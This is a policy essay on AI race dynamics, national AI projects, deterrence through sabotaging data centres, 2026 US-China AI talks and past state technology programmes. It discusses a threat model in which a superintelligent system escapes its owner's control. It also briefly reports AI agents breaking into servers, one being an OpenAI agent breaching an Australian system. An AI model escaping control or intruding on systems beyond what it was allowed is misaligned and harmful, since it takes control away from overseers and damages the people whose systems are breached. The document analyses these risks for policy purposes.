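Defenders of private development reasonably reply to the race model that companies also compete on reliability. In the model, every precaution causes delay, but a reader in the same online discussion objected that teams need at least some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. If so, a team gains nothing by skipping those precautions. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fits this view.

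But buyers reward only the precautions they can see. Competition is likely to preserve those and weaken others, such as protecting model weights from spies or looking for rare failures.

The model's other questionable assumption is that finishing first is worth much more than finishing second. That often isn't true of ordinary software, where a company that releases an equally good product three months late can still find plenty of customers, so it has little reason to take risks to release sooner. In the model's terms, its enmity is low. That could change if AI systems start to build their successors without much human help, because a three-month lead might then grow instead of shrinking. The laissez-faire reply is therefore much stronger for companies selling products than for companies automating their own research.

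Rivals also have a motive to expose each other's faults, since showing that a competitor's model is dangerous might win over some of its customers. Yet rivals seem to have uncovered none of the 2026 break-ins described earlier. A victim, a government tester, journalists and the developers' own reviews found them. Companies can test a rival's public models but not its unreleased ones, which did much of the damage. And since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had break-ins of their own, none was in a strong position to accuse the others.

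### From rival companies to rival countries

A single national project would end the race among American companies, but not the race with China. *Racing to the Precipice* recommends encouraging teams to merge and reducing the enmity between them. A national project would merge the American teams but could easily increase enmity with other countries, because a foreign government is likely to fear an American state project more than it fears a company selling chatbots.

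Under the formula for two teams, if the leading American company is 0.2 ahead of the next one and the enmity between them is 0.4, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If the companies then merge into a national project that has the same lead over a foreign project, but an enmity of 1, the chance rises to 80 percent. The national project would need a lead of 0.5 to be as safe as the companies were. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the national project, since American companies already have Chinese competitors. Still, Belfield's case for an allied partnership depends heavily on the partnership having a large lead.

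*AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a race between governments could make war between great powers more likely. Unlike a company, which may lose investors if it falls behind, a government that falls behind could bomb the leader's data centre.

People also often cite competition with China as a reason to have fewer rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should drop safeguards now to secure a technological lead and restore them later. He says the belief is correct only if the lead lasts, rules slow developers down substantially, and the country ends up safer overall.

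His best evidence concerns the first. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. A country that gives up safeguards for a lead that disappears within a year has made a bad trade. But the figures come from a report published in April 2025, so they are weak evidence of the gap in late 2026.

Abiri's evidence that rules slow developers only a little is weaker. He cites a pilot of a federal risk-management framework in which 67 percent of participants said the framework streamlined their processes. But a framework that helps companies organise their work is very different from an agency that can stop a release, and participants' opinions don't measure how fast they would have moved without the framework.

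In the race model, a leader with a smaller lead has to be less careful. Abiri draws the opposite lesson, that the leader should care less about winning because its rivals will soon catch up anyway. He is right if developers can copy each new ability within months. The race model is closer to the truth if the first developer to reach some level of capability can keep others from reaching it, as people who want a race to superintelligence usually believe.

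### How a race to superintelligence could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to build superintelligence would be a mistake even if the main assumptions of those who advocate it were correct. One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require a very sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one. The technology would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence by leaving rivals unable to threaten retaliation. The other assumption is that governments act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.

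These assumptions imply three dangers, which a country would have to survive one after another.

The first danger is war. If Chinese leaders believed that an American project would leave them defenceless, they would have reason to attack it before it was finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, in the hope that the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid this, and think all of them fail:

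- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might keep the project secret, but a project of that size needs enormous data centres and a great deal of power.
- China might expect to win and so see no need to attack, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time for safety.

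Spying offers no escape. If China can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, attacking becomes more attractive.

The second danger is loss of control. The two authors don't estimate how likely it is, but they argue that it is worse and more likely if AI can give its owner a decisive advantage. A system that could defeat every army could also defeat its owner's army if it stopped obeying. The sudden progress needed for such an advantage would also leave researchers little time to adapt their methods of control.

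The third danger arises if the project succeeds. A few people would then command a system stronger than the rest of their country, which would make it much easier for them to seize power, as Davidson and colleagues also warn. Even if Americans started the project to defend democracy from China, its leaders could use it to end democracy in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman give no overall odds of surviving all three dangers, but if a country had an 80 percent chance of surviving each one in turn, it would have about a 51 percent chance of surviving them all.

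#### A trust dilemma

People who accept these dangers may still think the race is inevitable, because each country would race whatever the other did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Their illustrative payoffs for one country are:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
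|---|---|---|
| **This country holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **This country races** | 2 | 1 |

Holding back is better than racing if the rival also holds back (10 against 2), but slightly worse if the rival races (0 against 1). Each country therefore needs some confidence that the other will hold back, though not certainty. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected value is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1 for racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, about 11 percent.

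That figure depends heavily on how much leaders value winning. If they valued racing alone at 9 instead of 2, they would hold back only if they were at least 50 percent confident that the rival would too. If they valued it above 10, they would race even against a rival they trusted completely, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. A president who expects to control superintelligence and doesn't fear a Chinese attack might well put it above 10. The argument is therefore strongest for leaders who accept the three dangers.

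*The Manhattan Trap* gives a hypothetical example of how a rational government could choose to race despite the risk. American officials think their own project has a 10 percent chance of escaping control. They put the chance that China will build superintelligence if they hold back at 20 percent, and consider that just as bad as losing control, so they race because the risk is lower. To change their minds, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent, which is difficult but far easier than bringing it to zero.

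#### Checking an agreement

Countries rarely agree to limit weapons, because inspections thorough enough to confirm compliance may also reveal enough to help a rival plan an attack. The problem is worst for technologies that both armies and civilians use everywhere. Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out a general AI treaty. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, because building it would take unusually large data centres visible to satellites, and no country's economy depends on it yet.

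They acknowledge that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, would make such a project harder to spot. A more immediate difficulty is that private companies also train commercial models in very large data centres. Inspectors would need access to the training itself, because satellite images of the buildings can't show whether the model inside will become a better programming assistant or something its developer can't control.

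An agreement would also require Washington to stop its own companies. A president can promise not to start a Manhattan Project for AI, but the promise would mean little to Beijing if OpenAI or Anthropic could build superintelligence anyway. A purely laissez-faire government can't end an international race, because it has no power to block a training run and so has nothing to offer in return for Chinese restraint.

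### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect countries to restrain each other, by force if necessary. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They reject a hands-off approach because it would let terrorists and rival states have dangerous models. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities that would trigger it. They reject a national project to monopolise superintelligence because China would respond before the United States finished it.

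They propose a balance of threats called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. If any country tries to dominate the others with AI, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. They would do so whether they expected the country to control its system or lose control of it, since either would threaten them. The attacks could escalate in stages:

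1. spies read the developers' messages and learn what to target;
2. hackers or insiders quietly spoil the training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme;
3. open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply;
4. missiles or bombs destroy the data centre;
5. the conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence already exists, because attacking a data centre is much easier than protecting it. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.

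They also recommend steps to keep the threats from causing a war. Countries would state in advance what they would do at each stage, put large data centres far from cities, and keep AI chips away from smugglers. Countries would also let inspectors distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary business. An AI might one day do the inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, so that no foreign inspector would see the site's secrets.

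The proposal could make competition safer in one respect. A country would be less likely to be sabotaged if it showed its rivals that its training was limited and well controlled. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, caution only slows a team down, but under this kind of deterrence it could also protect the team from attack.

#### Objections to deterrence

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the plan interesting but doubts several of its assumptions. The most basic is that every major power believes both that superintelligence is near and that its rivals would escalate to stop it. Leaders who thought superintelligence was science fiction would not risk a war over it. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly guessed that nobody would go far enough to prevent it, and a nuclear test is much easier to recognise than the beginning of superintelligence.

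The hardest problem for a rival may be knowing when to attack, because a company that hands a little more of its research to AI each month crosses no obvious line. A rival that attacks too early starts a conflict over a system that is still only a chatbot, but one that waits for proof may be too late. This uncertainty also gives developers a strong incentive to hide their progress.

Mowshowitz also doubts that limited sabotage would achieve much. Developers keep backups, so a ruined training run might set them back only a few months. Human saboteurs would become less effective as AI did more of the work and checked it for errors. Missiles would do more lasting damage but could start the kind of war the plan is meant to prevent.

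Keeping sabotage secret also weakens it as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert attacks partly because training runs often fail on their own, which would make sabotage hard to detect. But a government that blames its own engineers for a failed run will try again. To deter it, the attacker would have to let it know the run was sabotaged, and would then lose the protection of secrecy.

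These objections weaken the claim that deterrence already works much more than they weaken the case for the practical steps. Even people who doubt that China would bomb a data centre in Nevada could support inspections, clear warnings and better protection against chip smuggling.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit its development. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping decided that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials held the first one in September as part of a round of trade talks.

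During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The difference could matter later, because a treaty on superintelligence, as Katzke and Futerman use the term, would cover far less than a treaty on AI.

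Both statements scheduled another exchange by the end of November. Before Trump travelled to Shenzhen for a summit of Pacific leaders that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would continue the dialogue there. He wanted them to share good practices for testing advanced models and to set up a direct way to warn each other about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. It is unclear whether officials held separate talks or only discussed AI around the leaders' meeting.

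Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only something like the start of an invasion.

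The written statements released after the meeting don't mention the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account is compatible with the agreement but less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure AI "remains under human control". Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

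Keeping a person involved may not be enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two countries define which decisions must remain human. An officer with ten seconds to approve an attack is involved in the decision, but the machine has made most of it. Even a clear rule would be hard to check, because an inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether a person has to approve its targets.

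The understanding concerns the use of AI in war and leaves both countries free to build whatever they like. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to stay at the frontier because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

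After the summit, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). In terms of the trust dilemma, his comments on safety suggest that he values mutual restraint, but his comment about winning suggests that he values victory so much that he might race even if China held back.

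The incident channel could be the most useful result so far. If an American model broke into a Chinese ministry's server, as an OpenAI agent did in Australia, Beijing would have to decide whether the breach was an accident or an attack, and a quick explanation from Washington could prevent a dangerous mistake. But Washington can't explain a breach it doesn't know about. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about a breach it had already documented, and in December 2026 no federal AI law would have required it to tell Washington any sooner.

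## Whether a government can run frontier AI development

Government officials would need some expertise to understand a warning from OpenAI about a breach, and far more to run a frontier laboratory. Critics of state direction doubt that any government has that much. Governments have run big technical programmes before, with very different results. Much seems to have depended on whether officials knew what they wanted before they started, whether the product had to satisfy anyone besides the state, and whether others could still try a different method.

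| | Manhattan Project | US nuclear monopoly | Japan's Fifth Generation programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1942–1946 | 1946–1954 | 1982–1992 |
| Aim | An atomic bomb before Germany had one | More and better weapons, and peaceful uses of nuclear energy | Computers that could reason and understand ordinary language |
| Cost | About $2 billion | Roughly $12 billion by 1954, including the wartime project | About ¥54 billion, or $400 million |
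| Goal known in advance? | Yes | Yes for weapons, much less so for power stations | Only in outline |
| State the only customer? | Yes | For weapons | No |
| Could rivals test other methods? | Mostly inside the project | Only foreign governments | Yes |
| Result | Success in three years | Many weapons, no commercial power station | Working machines that few people wanted |

### The Manhattan Project

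The US government first funded uranium research in February 1940, with $6,000. The army took charge in the summer of 1942, and by August 1945 the country had tested one atomic device and dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), the scientists had four ways to produce material for a bomb in May 1942 and did not know which would work, so they recommended pushing all four towards production. In November they dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing. To save time, managers then skipped the pilot plants that would normally come before a factory. A single authority can evidently try several ideas at once if it is willing to pay for them, which partly answers Hayek.

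But the Manhattan Project also benefited from people its committees did not control. In 1940 the government's uranium committee decided that thermal diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, was not worth pursuing. A physicist kept working on it at a navy laboratory, and the project later built a thermal diffusion plant. British scientists, working separately, wrote a report that in 1941 persuaded the Americans that a bomb was possible within about two years. In the same report, they dismissed plutonium, which became the material for the Nagasaki bomb. The centrifuge, which the project reasonably gave up in 1942, eventually became the world's standard way to enrich uranium.

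The Manhattan Project is poor evidence that a government would be careful. Arthur Compton, who ran its Chicago laboratory, built the first nuclear reactor under a sports stand in the middle of the city without telling General Leslie Groves, the project's head, or the scientific committee above him. When they found out, Groves and a group of scientists took several days to satisfy themselves that the experiment was safe, then let it go ahead. The project had no domestic rival, which gave it the freedom to slow down that advocates of centralisation value, but its leaders hurried because they feared Germany.

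Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into factories. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, below Gosling's $2.2 billion. The production sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford took more than four fifths of that, and Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, took about 4 percent. Frontier AI similarly needs enormous industrial sites as well as clever researchers. According to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, the whole project would cost $30 billion to $50 billion today, and the B-29 bomber program cost more.

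Frontier AI differs from the atomic bomb most in having a less clearly defined goal. Everyone could tell whether a bomb had exploded, but researchers don't agree on what would count as AGI, and no single test shows that a model is under control. The bomb also had only one customer, who would take it at almost any price and in any shape that fitted an aircraft. A government would be in a fairly similar position if it wanted a model for one narrow military job, such as finding weaknesses in an enemy's networks, but not if it wanted one for schools, hospitals and small businesses.

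### The nuclear monopoly

Congress kept nuclear technology under government control after World War II. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian Atomic Energy Commission owned all the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that could make it. Private companies could work as contractors, but they couldn't own a reactor or patent a nuclear weapon.

The commission was very good at making weapons. When it took over in January 1947, the United States had fewer than 15 bombs, and by 1954 the country had about 1,700. The commission tested a hydrogen device in 1952 and also developed a reactor for the navy's first nuclear submarine. It made much slower progress on electricity. An experimental reactor in Idaho lit four light bulbs in December 1951, but by 1954 no American power station ran on nuclear energy, and the Soviet Union had connected a small nuclear power station to its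 grid.

In August 1954, Congress allowed companies to own nuclear reactors under a licence and patent their civilian inventions, though the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. Companies were slow to invest. The government paid for most of the first large nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, which started up in 1957. That same year, the Price-Anderson Act capped the industry's liability for accidents. Coal was cheap and reactors were expensive, so the earlier government monopoly was probably not the only reason for the slow start.

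The commission's record suggests that a state does better with things it will use itself than with things it has to sell. After 1954, the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought the promotion weakened the regulation, and Congress split the agency in 1974. Huddleston and DeHaven fear the same conflict if a government owns shares in the AI companies it regulates.

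A government monopoly on AI would be harder to enforce than the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, because AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium. Even the nuclear monopoly lasted only until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb it had built with the help of spies.

### Japan's Fifth Generation programme

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up a laboratory in Tokyo to build a new kind of computer that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge and talk with people in ordinary language. Most of its researchers were on loan from companies such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC. The plan alarmed American and British officials enough that both countries started their own programmes.

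The planners committed at the start to logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows, and to special hardware that would run it on many processors at once. By 1992 the laboratory had built working machines of this kind. But ordinary computers had improved so quickly that customers had little reason to buy specialized ones, and nobody had found a way to write down enough of the world's knowledge as rules. The ministry ended up offering the software free to anyone.

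Private investors made much the same mistake. Several American companies built special computers for the rule-based AI of the 1980s, and most of these companies had failed by the early 1990s. But researchers did not need to persuade a ministry before working on neural networks, and a few in Canada, the United States and elsewhere continued to do so. Japan's programme did not stop them. It cost Japanese taxpayers a modest sum and trained many engineers. If a single national project took over most of the world's advanced chips and backed the wrong method, the mistake would cost much more.

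Of the three cases, this one is closest to frontier AI in that its goal was uncertain and it had to please ordinary customers. A government starting today would have one big advantage over Japan, because it could begin by copying several companies that have already shown that training large neural networks works. But once it had to choose what to try next, it would face the same uncertainty Japan did.

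### What the state decides in China

China often serves as the example of state-directed AI, both for people who admire the approach and for people who fear it. Its government does direct a good deal:

- A national plan of 2017 set the aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, and a policy called "AI Plus", from August 2025, promotes its use across industry, science and public services.
- State investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, in January 2025, and many local governments have funds of their own.
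- Officials influence where companies build data centres, and some cities subsidise computing for start-ups.
- Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register the model with the authorities.
- Regulators have reportedly discouraged large companies from buying certain Nvidia chips, and some DeepSeek employees have reportedly faced limits on foreign travel.

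Registration lets the state block public release, and the state uses this power to control political content as well as safety. But the 2023 rules do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so, like many American proposals, they do not cover internal deployment.

In China, companies make most of the technical decisions. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), DeepSeek came out of High-Flyer, an investment firm, while Alibaba makes the Qwen models and Zhipu AI, which has its roots at Tsinghua University, makes GLM. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded DeepSeek's early work with the firm's money. DeepSeek decided to pursue AGI, designed its own training methods and let anyone download its models. Chinese leaders had not ordered its R1 model, but they embraced it when it impressed people around the world in January 2025.

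AGI was not the state's main aim either. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, finds little public evidence that Beijing regards an AGI breakthrough as a serious threat in the medium term. He thinks it cares more about widespread AI adoption, and that Chinese technologists have reason not to promote AGI because the Communist Party sees it as a possible source of instability. He calls DeepSeek an important exception. If he is right, China's most famous AI success came from a company pursuing a goal its government had not set. Webster acknowledges that Beijing could be pursuing AGI in secret, and outsiders would have trouble ruling this out.

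When the state did try to influence a technical choice, it seems to have gone badly. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training after repeated technical failures. Officials had a sensible reason to want independence from American suppliers, but they were in a poor position to know whether the chips were ready, which is the kind of knowledge Hayek thought planners would lack. Webster also notes that many of China's AI data centres are reportedly unused.

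The two countries' resources are hard to compare because figures for private investment omit state funds, which matter much more in China. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of about 23 to 1. China's national fund of January 2025 is equal to about two thirds of the country's private total, though its managers will spend the money over several years. The true gap is therefore smaller than 23 to 1, but nobody outside the Chinese government can say by how much.

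China is better evidence that a government can steer a private AI industry than that a government can build frontier models itself. Chinese AI companies compete fiercely, and the government has not merged them into a single project.

### Government testers in Washington and London

The US government has little AI expertise of its own to build on. Its testing centre, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's figure at about $15 million, because the centre also has a $10 million loan spread over two years. The British institute has almost six times that much funding and more than three times the staff.

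The British institute received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The British government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Pay is an obvious obstacle. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, points out that the American centre's entire $10 million in funding is less than a senior researcher at a top laboratory earns. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that it is hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in industry. He would like experts to serve "tours of duty". Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million a year, but his bill provides only $20 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI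 would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Yet the centre attracted good people. Transformer reports that many consider its technical staff, who included Christiano, among the strongest in Washington. The administration made poor use of them. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* recounts that in April the White House forced out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days, when it realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor left after three months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and more recently officials asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

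The centre also had little say in the decision to force Claude Fable 5 off the market. It seems to have tested the model a few days before the Commerce Department acted, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with influence over the president. No law requires anyone in the government to listen to the testers, and more money would not change that.

Britain has done better. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. Some of the American centre's work may have been confidential, so the comparison could be a little unfair. Still, the British example is good evidence that governments can hire people who understand frontier models. It is weaker evidence that a government could build such models, since a tester starts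 with a finished system and needs far less computing power.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched on 24 November 2025, is the nearest thing the United States has to a national AI project. The order in the Federal Register calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy leads it, under Darío Gil, its under secretary for science.

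Genesis uses AI for science and is not an attempt to build AGI. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Scientists share a platform that connects them to government data, supercomputers and AI tools. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* describes projects on the electricity grid, the causes of chronic disease, and the design and testing of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. The first year produced 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Graham (2026) reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that a round of awards in October was worth $159 million.

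Agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. Companies have added $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to their models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The government therefore still relies on private suppliers for some of the AI in its flagship programme.

Congress has been less generous than the comparison with the Manhattan Project would suggest. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office, mainly to set up AI supercomputers, and both chambers refused. A Senate committee has proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work in three parts of the department. Gil says the mission is "limited by funding". In December 1942, by contrast, Roosevelt approved $500 million for the secret Manhattan Project, when that was a far larger sum. Gosling observes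 that secrecy let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Today's open budgeting is better for taxpayers who want to know where their money goes, but it makes a fast national project less likely unless something frightens Congress.

The administration's budget request would also cut the National Science Foundation, which has funded AI research for decades, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). In November, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If Genesis grows while the rest of federal science shrinks, the government will repeat Japan's mistake of concentrating its money on fewer ideas.

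It will also be hard to know whether Genesis has worked. Scientists can publish twice as many papers without discovering twice as much, so in ten years officials could claim success almost regardless of the results.

### Hiring the companies

The Manhattan Project gives advocates of state direction a good reply to the complaint that governments lack talent and computing. The army officers who first ran it knew nothing about nuclear physics, so the government hired people who did. University laboratories did the research, and Groves appealed to the patriotism of managers at the chemical company DuPont to persuade them to design and run the plutonium plants. They had at first resisted and warned him that the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low.

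The government could get computing power through contracts. Companies that build data centres for OpenAI would build them for the government if it paid. The European Union plans something similar, a €20 billion scheme for public sites that would each house 100,000 advanced chips, according to the AI Now Institute. The difficulty for Washington is the amount of money required. Webster puts federal spending on AI research at $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, a little over 1 percent of that year's private investment in American AI. A government project at the frontier would need a budget many times larger, and Congress has just refused $1.2 billion.

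Contracting for talent is more complicated, because somebody in the government has to judge the contractor's advice. In the 1940s many of the best physicists worked at universities and could tell Groves when a company was wrong. He did not always keep reviewers separate from contractors. The committee that gave the project its last review in 1942 consisted of a professor and three DuPont representatives, though it ranked another method above the plutonium work that Groves wanted from DuPont. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier AI laboratory work for one or used to. An administration that removes an expert because he once worked at Anthropic will find it hard to hire anyone who can check a contractor's claims. A strong testing centre would therefore be useful even to people who want the government to build AI itself.

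AI companies also have more choice than DuPont did. DuPont had no other buyer for plutonium and accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs. An AI laboratory can sell the same model to millions of customers, so it would want a high price to work only for the government, unless the law forced it to. A company that kept its other customers would still have a business to protect and could set terms, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

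DuPont left the plutonium plant in 1946, and General Electric took over. The government could change contractors because it owned the buildings, the equipment and the designs. To have the same freedom with an AI laboratory, it would need to own the data centres, the model's weights and the training software. Enough of the laboratory's researchers would also have to be willing to stay.
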